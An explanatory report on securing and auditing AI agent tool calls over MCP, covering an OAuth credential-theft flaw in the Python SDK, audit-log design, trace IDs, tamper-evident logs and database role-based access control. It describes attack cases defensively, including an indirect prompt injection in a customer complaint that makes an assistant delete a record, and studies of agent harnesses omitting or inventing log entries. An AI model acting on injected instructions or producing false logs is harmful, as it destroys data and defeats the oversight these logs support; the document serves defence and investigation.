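An unattended agent usually proves its identity to the login service with a client secret. Anyone who obtains the secret can get tokens as that agent. For more than a year, malicious servers could trick MCP's official Python kit into sending the secret to the wrong place. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the maintainers' security advisory and the findings of Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw.

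The weakness was in how a client learns from the MCP server where to log in. This is harmless when the company runs both the MCP server and the login service, but an agent may also connect to someone else's tool server. Affected versions of the kit did not always check the login settings that the server supplied. A malicious server could direct the client to a login service run by the attacker. It could also supply settings that named the company's real login service but gave the attacker's address as the place to exchange codes for tokens. The client would then send the attacker its secret and, in an interactive login, the one-time code and the PKCE secret as well, which defeats PKCE.

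Cycode tested the full exchange and obtained a valid token with all the application's permissions. In the interactive case, the user sees the genuine login page and has no reason to be suspicious. The maintainers rated that case 6.5 out of 10 and the two unattended login methods 7.5, because those work without anyone clicking anything.

The `iss` check that MCP added in July would not necessarily catch the second trick, because the real service did send the login reply and the issuers would match. The client has to know which login service its credentials belong to before it uses information from a tool server, so the July revision requires clients to bind credentials to their issuer. Duende Software (2026), which makes software for running login services, lists this requirement among the changes that need no action from the login service. A login service can do little to help, since an attacker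 who presents the right code and secrets looks just like the real client.

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the kit fix the flaw by first working out the expected login service, then rejecting details that name a different one. For the two unattended methods, however, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". The developer has to state which login service the secret belongs to, because these methods have no interactive login from which the kit could learn it. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

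Developers also need to clear the client registrations that older versions stored, because those have no issuer attached and an upgrade doesn't add one. If an agent may already have connected to an untrusted server, the agent's owner should revoke its tokens and replace its secret. Until the secret is replaced, an attacker who has it can keep obtaining tokens in the agent's name, and the ticket service will log the attacker's calls as the agent's.

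## What can investigators learn when tool calls are not tied to a person?

Investigators usually start where the damage appears, which for an AI tool call is often a database. If the tool server logged in to the database with a service account, the database log shows only that account. They then have to trace the call back through the logs of the tool server and the AI application, and may find that the three logs have no field in common.

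### One deleted record

In another invented example, 40 staff at a company can each use three AI applications: a support assistant, a sales assistant and a reporting agent. All three call the same tool server, which uses a single database account, `mcp_app`. On 19 November a manager notices that customer 7719's record is missing and asks who deleted it.

| System | What it logged | What the log lacks |
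|---|---|---|
| Database | 17 November, 14:32:07: `mcp_app` ran `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7719` | The person and the application |
| Tool server | 14:32:06: `delete_customer` ran successfully | The person, the application and the customer number |
| AI applications | Who had a conversation open, and the time of each tool call | The name of the tool and its arguments |

The database entry alone could have come from any of the 40 people using any of the three applications, which makes 120 possible pairs. It could also have come from someone who knew the `mcp_app` password and never used the tool server. The server's entry makes that second explanation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out any of the 120 pairs.

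Investigators can learn more from timing. Suppose the application logs show 19 user-assistant pairs with a conversation open at 14:32, when the deletion happened. Four of them sent a tool call within five seconds of it: Ana with the support assistant, Ana with the reporting agent, Ben with the support assistant, and a colleague with the sales assistant. The investigators need a margin of a few seconds because clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. The same method might have left one pair on a quiet evening or dozens on a busy server. It can also wrongly exclude the real caller, since somebody who had scheduled the reporting agent weeks earlier would have had no conversation open.

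Two more fields in the server's log, a verified user ID and the client ID from the user's token, would have identified the user and application without relying on timing. The user ID reduces the 120 possible pairs of user and application to the three that include Ana, and the client ID reduces those three to one if each application has its own client ID. The server also has to log the customer number, or an ID that it shares with the database, so that investigators don't confuse Ana's call with one that deleted a different customer in the same second. The self-reported `clientInfo` name would reduce the 120 pairs to 40, but only if it were true.

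Identifying Ana may not be enough, because she could have had two tasks running, and investigators will want to know what else the same task changed. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs can't always answer this. They call the authority a person gives an agent a delegation. If the logs contain at least two events but don't record which delegation each belongs to, an investigator can divide the events between two delegations in different ways that fit the logs equally well. Better analysis software can improve the guess, but it can't establish which division is correct.

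### What a useful record holds

The NSA found that MCP gives basic guidance on logging but leaves developers to decide what an audit log must contain. It reports that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data, which makes incidents much harder to investigate, especially when several organisations share a server. It advises operators to log every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. It also advises them to keep source information from the HTTP headers and send the logs to their existing security monitoring systems, where staff can look for signs such as repeated requests or authorisation failures.

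For the deleted customer, the tool server could have written a record like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-17T14:32:06.981Z",
  "user": {"issuer": "https://login.example.com", "subject": "ana"},
  "agent": "support-assistant",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example.com/client.json",
  "tool": "delete_customer",
  "arguments": {"customer_id": "7719"},
  "decision": "allowed",
  "policy": "customer-records, version 12",
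  "result_sha256": "b81f...c2",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736"
}
```

| Field | Where the server gets it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verified user | The token, after checking it | Whose permission the call used |
| Acting agent | The token, if it has an `act` claim or similar | Whether an agent was acting for the user |
| Client | The client ID tied to the token | Which application sent the call |
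| Tool and arguments | The call | What the caller asked for, and for which record |
| Authorisation decision | The server's own check | Whether a rule allowed the call, and which version of it |
| Result hash | The server's calculation | Whether a saved copy of the result matches what the server returned |
| Trace ID | The client's request | Which other events may belong to the same work |

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and almost any change to the data produces a different hash. The server can therefore keep a hash as evidence of a long result without storing the result. It should also log the calls it refuses, because investigators would see a successful deletion differently if it followed nine refused ones.

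Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* that investigators can't check a rule if no relevant log entry contains a field the rule depends on, however many events a company logs. For instance, if only team leaders may delete customer records, investigators can't tell from a log without user IDs whether somebody broke the rule.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has a draft standard on identity for AI agents, IETF (2026), that sets a similar minimum. Audit records must include:

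- the authenticated agent
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
- the time and an ID that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with the reason

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum information to record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list covers the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record could meet the minimum by showing that Ana's agent deleted a customer, without showing which customer. A working group has since adopted the draft under a new name, but it isn't final and its wording may change.

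Some companies will soon be legally required to keep logs. Zhao cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to one group of high-risk uses and from August 2028 to high-risk products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question.

### Trace IDs after July 2026

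Under the older protocol, investigators could group calls by session ID if the server issued and logged one. The protocol no longer has sessions, so they can't group calls this way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers also deprecated MCP's logging feature in July. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces, or, for stdio servers, the error output of the server's process.

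Investigators probably lose little from the end of the logging feature. It let a server send log messages to its client, which is useful for debugging but a poor way to keep the server's only audit record. A server may now send these messages only if the client asks for them in the request being handled.

The July text documents three tracing fields that belong in a request's `_meta` block: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The most useful here is `traceparent`, which contains one ID for a whole chain of work and another for the step that made the call. When Ana sends a message, her assistant can create a trace ID and attach it to every resulting tool call. If the server logs that ID and passes it to the database, investigators can search the assistant, server and database logs for the same ID without having to match entries by timestamp.

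A trace ID isn't evidence of identity, however, because the client writes it. Ben could copy the ID from one of Ana's calls into his own, making the two calls look like parts of the same job. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the fields mentions only that they may contain correlation IDs, which developers should handle under their existing data rules. It doesn't require anyone to sign or verify the fields. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby kit passes them through unchanged, which is right for tracing but also preserves false values. An application could put `user=ana` in `baggage`, which accepts arbitrary labels, but this would be no better as evidence than `clientInfo`. The server has to take the user's identity from the verified token and log the trace ID beside it.

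Genuine trace IDs can also split up a single task, because an agent that reads several documents at once or retries failed calls may start a new trace each time. Mishra and Sharad, of Cisco's log-analysis business Splunk, measured the effect on simulated logs. Grouping events by trace ID found a median of only 6% of a delegation's events when agents worked in parallel across several tools, and 4% when they retried often. Grouping events that happened close together found nearly all of them, but also included other people's events. The median number of different groupings that fitted the same logs ranged from 130 to 10,856, depending on the workflow. The simulation was a stress test in which only 60–80% of events had trace IDs, so it shows how badly these methods can fail but not how often they do in ordinary companies.

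Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway between agents and tools assign an ID to each delegation, tie it to the authenticated user and attach it to every later call, including calls by sub-agents. If a call arrives without that information, the gateway records it as "unknown", so that investigators can tell a missing identity from a missing log entry. In a small test, this method added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Tying the ID to the user matters more than the ID itself, because a compromised program could otherwise label its own calls with somebody else's delegation. The gateway does not record calls that bypass it.

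### Can the log itself be trusted?

Someone who can delete a customer record may also be able to edit a log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If an administrator later changes "ana" to "ben" in one entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in the next. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, includes a function that recalculates the hashes from the start and reports the first mismatch.

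An administrator with full control of the log can get around this by rewriting every later entry as well. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends regularly copying the newest hash to an outside store that nobody can overwrite, so that a rewritten chain would no longer match the copy. Signatures add evidence of which system wrote the entries. Nian and colleagues report that a system that checked each call and wrote signed, chained records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

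A valid hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the log entries since the system wrote them. The entries could have been false or incomplete from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a harness, the program that runs an agent and usually writes its log. The researchers made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

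Logs can also omit events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, left tool calls the model had requested out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. It rejected some replies, for instance when the model requested several calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so omitting them matters less than omitting a deletion that did run, but nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

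Investigators can't rely on careful reading to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers noticed only 37% of the changes. Checking against a separate record that the harness didn't write worked far better. The researchers recorded everything that passed between harness and model, and compared the two accounts in both directions. On runs they had not used to design the checks, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

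In the deleted-customer case, the AI application, the tool server and the database already write separate logs. If the server's log contains a deletion that the support assistant's log lacks, investigators have found either a fault or a forgery. The comparison is less reliable if one administrator can edit all three logs. It is also less reliable if the server and the database copied the user's name from the assistant, because all three logs would then show "ana" although nobody had checked the name.

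### How well do people reconstruct events?

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as police or a company's security team might. They installed it on a virtual machine and compared the disk before and after each action. OpenClaw's transcripts contained the user's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results, with an ID linking each call to its result. For messages sent through Telegram, the transcripts also included the sender's name and account number. Investigators could often trace a person's request to a tool call.

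Some evidence was missing, though. OpenClaw deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours, so those from 17 November may have been gone by the time the manager noticed the missing customer on the 19th. It also didn't store the exact text the model received at each decision. Investigators can't recover that text by running the agent again, because the same input may lead to different actions.

Missing links between records can also lead an investigator to guess. Yun, Kim and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, 2026) used 64 saved cases in which AI agents carried out tasks at a simulated bank. The agents cited their sources with short labels such as `in-3`. The researchers withheld the table that linked labels to documents, then asked two language models to identify the cited sources. In 28 cases nobody could establish the source without the table, but Claude Sonnet named one in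 26 and was right 22 times. A reader without the table couldn't have told the 22 correct answers from the four wrong ones, so none of the 26 would have been safe to report as a finding. With the table, both models gave more answers that the records supported.

A log that identifies the caller as `u-2217` is useful only while somebody keeps a record of which employee had that ID and when. If the company deletes the record or gives the ID to a new employee, investigators may confidently attribute the call to the wrong person.

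Investigators can recover some information without logs, but the methods are weak. Nian and colleagues describe one that hides statistical marks in the text each agent generates. With every agent identifier removed, it still attributed 21–24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. It distinguishes agents, so it wouldn't show whether Ana or Ben had been using one.

All of this evidence comes from experiments, most on simulated tasks. The NSA warns that weak access control leads to "untraceable access", but doesn't describe an investigation that failed because of it. So it is unclear how often missing identities have stopped a real company from finding out who did something. The experiments show that the problem can arise even when every program works as its developers intended.

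### A correct name does not prove intention

Suppose now that the server's record is complete and genuine, and names Ana. She had asked the support assistant to summarise a complaint, but the complaint contained hidden text telling the assistant to delete customer 7719, and it did. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The record is correct, but Ana never asked for the deletion and may not have known about it.

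Better identity checks wouldn't change that record. Mishra and Sharad state that their system attributes an injected action to the delegation it ran under and doesn't judge whether anybody intended the action. To judge intent, investigators need the assistant's transcript, which would show what Ana typed and what the complaint contained.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest placing each action on a scale: directly instructed by the user, an interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. A transcript in which Ana asks only for a summary would rule out a direct instruction. If investigators had only the server's log, the deletion would be indeterminate. The model's written reasoning may help, but many providers release only a summary of it. Investigators shouldn't treat the reasoning as a full account of why the model acted.

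Researchers are also working on ways to trace a tool call to the text that caused it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) mentions work that attributes calls either to the user's intention or to untrusted content. Its own method lets an investigator ask a narrower question, such as where one argument came from. For customer 7719, the method could point to the complaint. That would be a good lead, but it estimates what influenced the model and wouldn't prove what Ana wanted.

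An approval prompt gives some further evidence if the approval reaches a system other than the assistant. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company requires a person to approve every outside email with an attachment. An agent sends one after a confirmation in its chat window. The company's mail system logs the delivery, but its authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and file. If the authorisation server's log is complete, the email broke the rule, even if the user clicked "yes" and meant to approve it. The IETF draft also treats a click in the agent's own interface as insufficient and requires the agent to link it to a permission from the authorisation server.

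A properly recorded approval still wouldn't show that Ana had read the prompt or understood it. Zhao says that no record can establish what an approver understood or intended. Investigators who find Ana's name in the log can fairly conclude that the call used her authority, but they need more evidence to accuse her of deleting the customer.

### Private data in the logs

Detailed logs create a privacy problem. The NSA's advice to record exact parameters is sensible for a deletion, where the only parameter is a customer number. But for a tool that sends emails or updates medical notes, the parameters may contain the whole message or note. A log could also keep a full copy of a customer's record after the company had deleted the original at the customer's request.

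Storing a hash in place of the data protects long texts but gives little protection to short, predictable ones, because anyone can calculate the hash of every possible phone number and look for a match. The server can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. For tokens, the IETF draft recommends that servers log an identifier or a hash, never the full token, which a reader of the log could reuse.

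*aiAuthZ* offers a way to delete private content without breaking the hash chain. It stores the content encrypted and calculates the chain from hashes of that content and the decisions. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content and records the deletion, and the chain still passes verification. Investigators could then show that Ana's assistant called `delete_customer` and that the server allowed it, but anything in the cleared fields would be gone.

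The company has to choose a retention period that gives it time to discover a problem without keeping people's conversations indefinitely. It also has to check that deletion works. Gruber and Hilgert found that deleting a conversation in OpenClaw only renamed the transcript file and removed it from the index. The text stayed on the disk, where investigators and anyone else with access to the machine could read it.

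## How do databases know which person is behind a shared connection?

If Ana had logged in to the customer database under her own name, the database would have checked her permissions and could have logged `ana` beside the deletion. It logged `mcp_app` instead because the tool server held the connection. Web applications created the same problem long before AI agents existed, and database developers have found several ways to deal with it. All of them start from a permission model in which every session belongs to one user.

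### Users, roles and sessions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) is the starting point for the standard account of role-based access control (RBAC). Its base model, RBAC0, has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A user is normally a person, and a role is a job function such as support agent. A permission is approval for one kind of access to one or more objects, such as updating the ticket table. When a user opens a session, some or all of that user's roles become active in it.

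Two relations and two functions connect the sets:

```
UA ⊆ U × R         which users hold which roles
PA ⊆ P × R         which permissions belong to which roles
user:  S → U       the one user behind each session
roles: S → 2^R     the roles active in each session
```

UA (user assignment) and PA (permission assignment) are lists of pairs. A user can hold many roles, and many users can hold the same role. The last line gives each session a subset of the roles that UA assigns to its user. That subset can change while the session is open, but the session always keeps the same user.

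A session's permissions are the union of the permissions of its active roles:

```
permissions(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }   over all r in roles(s)
```

Suppose Ines holds two roles. `support_agent` permits reading and updating tickets, and `refund_clerk` permits reading tickets and creating refunds. If she activates both, her session has three permissions, because both roles include reading tickets. If she activates only `support_agent`, her session has two permissions and she can't create a refund. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a user can keep a powerful role switched off until a task needs it.

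The definitions also guarantee that every permitted action traces back to a user who was entitled to it. If a session may delete a ticket, one of its active roles must include that permission, and UA must assign that role to the session's user. The guarantee depends on the function `user`, which is needed to work out which roles the session may activate.

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes the model as a set of operations that software should provide. `CreateSession` takes a user's name and a set of roles, and is valid only if the user exists and holds those roles. It doesn't require proof of identity, so the login has to happen elsewhere. `CheckAccess` then takes a session, an operation and an object, but not a user, and returns yes or no. If a system opened the session for the wrong person, every later check will use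 that person's roles.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted the proposal in 2004, according to NIST, and now lists that edition as historical. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004) includes a function, `session_users`, that maps each session to its user. The 2001 draft had defined the link in the other direction, from each user to a set of sessions. That definition alone would have allowed two users to share a session, but the draft's prose ruled this out. In one place, the standard's wording describes a user's permissions as covering all of that user's sessions, but the formula covers one session at a time, as in the 1996 model.

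RBAC can also prevent one person from doing two jobs that are meant to be a check on each other. ANSI gives the example of a company that forbids anyone to hold three of the four roles in its purchasing process. This rule works only if each person is a separate user. If a clerk and a manager both connect as `mcp_app`, the system can't detect whether one person requested and approved the same payment.

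MCP doesn't require a session or request to be linked to a user, so a server that uses role-based access control (RBAC) has to provide that link (the `user` function in RBAC) itself.

### The same rules in SQL

SQL, the language of most business databases, has commands that correspond to the two relations. This example uses PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. An administrator creates a ticket table, a role and a login for Ines:

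```sql
CREATE TABLE tickets (id int PRIMARY KEY, team text, status text);
CREATE TABLE customers (id int PRIMARY KEY, name text);
INSERT INTO tickets VALUES
  (4821, 'support', 'open'),
  (4822, 'support', 'open'),
  (5107, 'fraud',   'open');

CREATE ROLE support_agent;
CREATE ROLE ines LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT, UPDATE, DELETE ON tickets TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO support_agent;
GRANT support_agent TO ines;

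REVOKE DELETE ON tickets FROM support_agent;
```

Each `GRANT ... ON` adds pairs to PA, and `GRANT support_agent TO ines` adds one to UA. The four CRUD permissions (create, read, update and delete) are `INSERT`, `SELECT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` in SQL. The administrator never granted `INSERT`, and the last line takes `DELETE` away again. Ines then logs in and runs three queries:

| Query | Result |
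|---|---|
| `SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE id = 4821;` | `open` |
| `UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 4821;` | `UPDATE 1` (one row changed) |
| `DELETE FROM tickets WHERE id = 4821;` | `ERROR: permission denied for table tickets` |

The update needs both `UPDATE` and `SELECT` permissions because the query has to read the `id` column to find its row. According to Postgres Pro's *Privileges*, a user needs `SELECT` to refer to existing values in an `UPDATE` or `DELETE`.

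`REVOKE` removes a grant but doesn't forbid anything. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a role has all the privileges granted to it directly, through other roles and through `PUBLIC`, a group that includes everyone. If Ines held another role that could delete tickets, her third query would succeed. This follows the 1996 model by Sandhu and colleagues, in which permissions only add access and a denial is a separate constraint.

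PostgreSQL differs from the model in other ways. It uses the word "role" for both users and groups, so `ines` is a role that can log in. It normally activates all of a user's roles at once, without requiring the user to choose. Superusers, its most powerful administrators, bypass permission checks.

### One account for everybody

These permissions work well when Ines logs in to the database herself, but people who use a website or an AI assistant rarely do. The application logs in for them, and it usually keeps a connection pool, a set of open database connections that it assigns to requests as they arrive.

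Connection pools save time, because opening a connection requires several messages and a login, and PostgreSQL starts a separate process for each one. PostgreSQL also usually allows only 100 connections at a time, so a website with 2,000 people online can't give each person their own. With a pool, the site might keep 20 connections open, use one for a few milliseconds to answer a request from Ines, and then reuse it for Ben. Because every connection must be able to serve any user, the developer opens them all under one account, such as `web_app`.

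This arrangement still satisfies the RBAC definitions. Each database session has exactly one user, `web_app`, which stays the same while hundreds of people use the session. Sandhu and colleagues even allow a "user" to be a computer. But the session's permissions now trace back to a program instead of a person, so an auditor who checks the database to see who can delete tickets will find `web_app`.

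The application then has to enforce each person's access rules. To show Ines only her own team's tickets, its developers add `WHERE team = 'support'` to every query. If one query omits that condition, she sees the fraud team's tickets too, because the shared account has permission to read them. A tool server that connects as `mcp_app` works in the same way, so the web application is its closest precedent.

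### Switching role inside a transaction

An application can keep its shared connections and tell the database which role to use for each piece of work. In PostgreSQL it does this with `SET ROLE`, which makes the database check permissions as though the named role had logged in, according to PostgreSQL's *SET ROLE* documentation.

First the administrator allows `mcp_app` to become Ines:

```sql
GRANT ines TO mcp_app WITH INHERIT FALSE;
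```

Without `INHERIT FALSE`, `mcp_app` would normally have Ines's permissions all the time, along with those of everyone else it could switch to. With it, the account has to switch first. For each request, the ticket server then runs a transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL ROLE ines;
UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 4822;
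COMMIT;
```

`LOCAL` ends the role switch when the transaction ends. A plain `SET ROLE` would last until the server reversed it or closed the connection, so if the server failed to reverse it before returning the connection to the pool, Ben's next request could run as Ines.

A developer can also get this wrong by leaving out `BEGIN`. VMware's *SET ROLE* warns that the local form has no effect outside a transaction, so the update would run as `mcp_app`. If `mcp_app` has no permissions of its own on the table, the query fails and somebody notices. If it has broad permissions, the query succeeds under the wrong identity, so it is safer to give the shared account almost nothing except the right to switch roles.

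This works only if each person has their own database role, which is practical for a support desk of 40 people but awkward for a shop with a million customers. Developers can instead switch to a shared role such as `support_agent`, but then the database applies the correct permissions for the job without identifying the person.

### Passing the user's identity as a setting

Applications with many users more often send the user's ID as a session setting, a named value that the database keeps for the connection. The database treats the value as an identity only if somebody writes a rule that uses it.

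Row-level security provides such a rule. Ordinary grants cover whole tables or columns, whereas a row-level policy is a condition that PostgreSQL tests on each row. The ticket database could store who belongs to which team and use that in a policy:

```sql
CREATE TABLE team_members (user_id text, team text);
INSERT INTO team_members VALUES ('ines', 'support');

GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON tickets TO mcp_app;
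GRANT SELECT ON team_members TO mcp_app;

ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_team ON tickets
  USING (team IN (
    SELECT m.team FROM team_members m
    WHERE m.user_id = current_setting('app.user_id', true)));
```

The condition reads the setting `app.user_id`, looks up that person's teams and accepts a ticket only if it belongs to one of them. For each request, the ticket server verifies Ines's token and puts her ID into the setting:

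```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.user_id', 'ines', true);
SELECT id FROM tickets;
UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 5107;
COMMIT;
```

The final `true` in the second line limits the setting to this transaction, as `LOCAL` does for roles. The query for ticket numbers returns only 4821 and 4822, although it has no `WHERE` clause. The update returns `UPDATE 0` because ticket 5107 belongs to the fraud team and PostgreSQL skips the row without raising an error. The ticket server has to check the number of changed rows, or the model may wrongly tell Ines that it closed the ticket.

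According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the same condition applies to the new version of a row, so Ines gets an error if she tries to move one of her own tickets to the fraud team. The policy works alongside the grants, so `mcp_app` still can't delete tickets. If nobody has set `app.user_id`, no row passes. If the database used role switching instead, the policy could compare `user_id` with `current_user`, the role in force at that moment.

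Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row-level security policies, and a table's owner normally does too. The owner is usually the account that created the table, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*. If an application creates its own tables and then queries them with the same account, its policies have no effect. Using separate accounts or setting `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` on the table fixes this. Developers should also test policies through the account that the application uses, because a test as an administrator will show every row.

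A smaller weakness is that policies that look things up in another table can rely on outdated values. In an example from PostgreSQL's documentation, an administrator lowers a user's access level and then writes a secret into a row that the user could previously read. If the user's query was already waiting for that row, it can return the new text, because the policy checked the access level from when the query began. Similarly, in the ticket table, someone who has just left a team might briefly see a change meant only for the remaining members. Extra locking prevents this but slows the database.

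### Proxy authentication

With role switching and settings, the database session still belongs to the shared account. Oracle's database offers proxy authentication, which lets an application open a session that belongs to the user:

```sql
ALTER USER ines GRANT CONNECT THROUGH mcp_app WITH ROLE support_agent;
```

The ticket server can then log in as `mcp_app[ines]` with its own password. Oracle opens a session for Ines, restricts it to the role `support_agent`, and records `mcp_app` as the proxy. A pool can keep its network connections open and run short sessions for different people over them, which preserves most of the speed benefit of pooling.

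This fits the RBAC model best, because the function `user` returns Ines again. The database also has both names, just as a token from an exchange identifies Ines as the subject and the ticket server as the actor. The administrator decides whom `mcp_app` may represent and can exclude powerful accounts. Oracle can also require the user's own password, but the ticket server would then have to handle it, which OAuth is meant to avoid.

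### Login user and current role

Each method leaves different names for an audit log to record. PostgreSQL keeps two. `session_user` is normally the account that logged in, and `current_user` is the role whose permissions apply now. After `SET LOCAL ROLE ines`, they differ:

```
SELECT session_user, current_user;

 session_user | current_user
--------------+--------------
 mcp_app      | ines
```

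| Method | Login user | Current role | Where Ines's name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account only | `mcp_app` | `mcp_app` | Nowhere |
| Switching role | `mcp_app` | `ines` | Current role |
| Session setting | `mcp_app` | `mcp_app` | `app.user_id` |
| Proxy authentication (Oracle) | `ines`, through `mcp_app` | `ines` | Login user |

An ordinary PostgreSQL log may not contain any of these names. By default it records failed statements but not successful ones, and starts each line with only a time and a process number. An administrator can set it to include the user's name and record every change to data, but the name shown is the login user's, so a ticket that Ines closed through role switching appears under `mcp_app`. The line `SET LOCAL ROLE ines` appears only if the administrator logs every statement, and an investigator then has to match it to the update by process number. The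 pgAudit extension makes the log easier to search by adding the type of statement and the table affected, but it doesn't add Ines's name.

Developers can record all the names with a trigger, a function the database runs whenever a row changes. The trigger writes a row to an audit table with the login user, the current role, the value of `app.user_id`, and the ticket before and after the change. Investigators would then have one record with both Ines's name and the name of the program that acted for her.

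Triggers also have limits. They don't run when somebody only reads data, so they can't record who looked at a customer's address. The audit row is part of the same transaction as the change, so it disappears if the transaction fails. A developer may also make the trigger function run with its owner's permissions, so that users can't write to the audit table directly. Inside that function `current_user` is the owner, so a trigger that records `current_user` would log the owner's name for every change.

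### A name that the application supplies

The database can apply its rules to Ines only if it has the right name. The application supplies that name in all these designs except Oracle's option of requiring the user's password. If the ticket server took the name from a tool argument such as `requested_by` instead of the verified token, the database would apply the team rule to whichever name the model wrote, even if it was the wrong one.

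The document search tool that Padilla found put its caller's text straight into a query. If an attacker could run whole SQL commands through such a tool, using the shared account, role switching wouldn't contain them. Any user may run `RESET ROLE`, and according to PostgreSQL's documentation, switching roles doesn't reduce the set of roles a user can switch to next. The attacker could therefore leave Ines's role and take Ben's. They could change a session setting just as easily. DevSnippets' *Row-Level Security Policies*, a page of sample code, includes a policy that opens every document if the setting `app.role` equals `admin`. In an application that copied it, an attacker would need one extra command to read every document. The sample also uses a plain `SET`, which in a pool could leave one user's ID on the connection for the next user.

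These methods are still useful because many faults are simple mistakes. If a developer forgets the team condition in one query, a row-level policy prevents the leak. Restricting the roles that `mcp_app` may take also limits an attacker, provided that none of them are administrator roles. With the shared account alone, the attacker would have all its permissions from the start.

The database could check evidence from the user's login instead of trusting the application to identify the user. PostgreSQL 18, released in September 2025, can accept an OAuth token when a connection opens. The session then belongs to the person the token identifies, so the application can't reuse the connection for anyone else, and Ines's requests again need their own connection.

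## Would database roles and permissions work for AI tool calls?

A tool call resembles a database command because, in both cases, a caller asks to run a named operation on some data and the system decides whether to allow it. A company could therefore give each role a list of tools, as a database gives each role a list of tables and commands. This works well for tools that do one fixed thing, but less well for general-purpose tools and for agents that combine several permitted calls.

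### A role table for the support desk

Suppose the support desk's server offers six tools. The administrator marks each one as create, read, update or delete and decides which of three roles may use it:

| Tool | Type | `support_agent` | `refund_clerk` | `team_leader` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | Read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `close_ticket` | Update | Yes | No | Yes |
| `get_customer` | Read | Yes | No | Yes |
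| `update_customer` | Update | No | No | Yes |
| `create_refund` | Create | No | Yes | No |
| `delete_customer` | Delete | No | No | Yes |

Ines holds `support_agent` and `refund_clerk`, which together give her four tools. Ana holds `team_leader`, which gives her five. A call succeeds if any of the person's roles permits the tool, so four calls would go as follows:

1. Ines calls `close_ticket` on ticket 4821. The server allows it because she is a support agent.
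2. Ines calls `create_refund` for the same customer. The server allows it because she is a refund clerk.
3. Ines calls `update_customer` on customer 7719. Neither of her roles permits this, so the server refuses.
4. Ana calls `delete_customer` on customer 7719. The server allows it because she is a team leader.

If hidden text in a complaint had tricked Ana's assistant into making that last call, as in the earlier example, the server would still have allowed it. The table only covers what Ana may do, and she may delete customers.

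### When the agent has limits of its own

The company can also limit the assistant itself, whoever is using it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, distinguish the user's authority from that of the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent. A user may ask for something that the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. To respect both limits, the server should allow a call only if the user and the agent both hold the right:

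```
rights(user)        = tools permitted by any of the user's roles
rights(user, agent) = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent)
```

Roles add to one another, whereas the agent's limits can only take rights away. Suppose the company lets the support assistant use `get_ticket`, `close_ticket`, `get_customer` and `update_customer`. The same four calls now give different results:

| Call | User has the right | Assistant has the right | Roles alone | Both required |
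|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines closes ticket 4821 | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ines issues a refund | Yes | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Ines updates customer 7719 | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| Ana deletes customer 7719 | Yes | No | Allowed | Refused |

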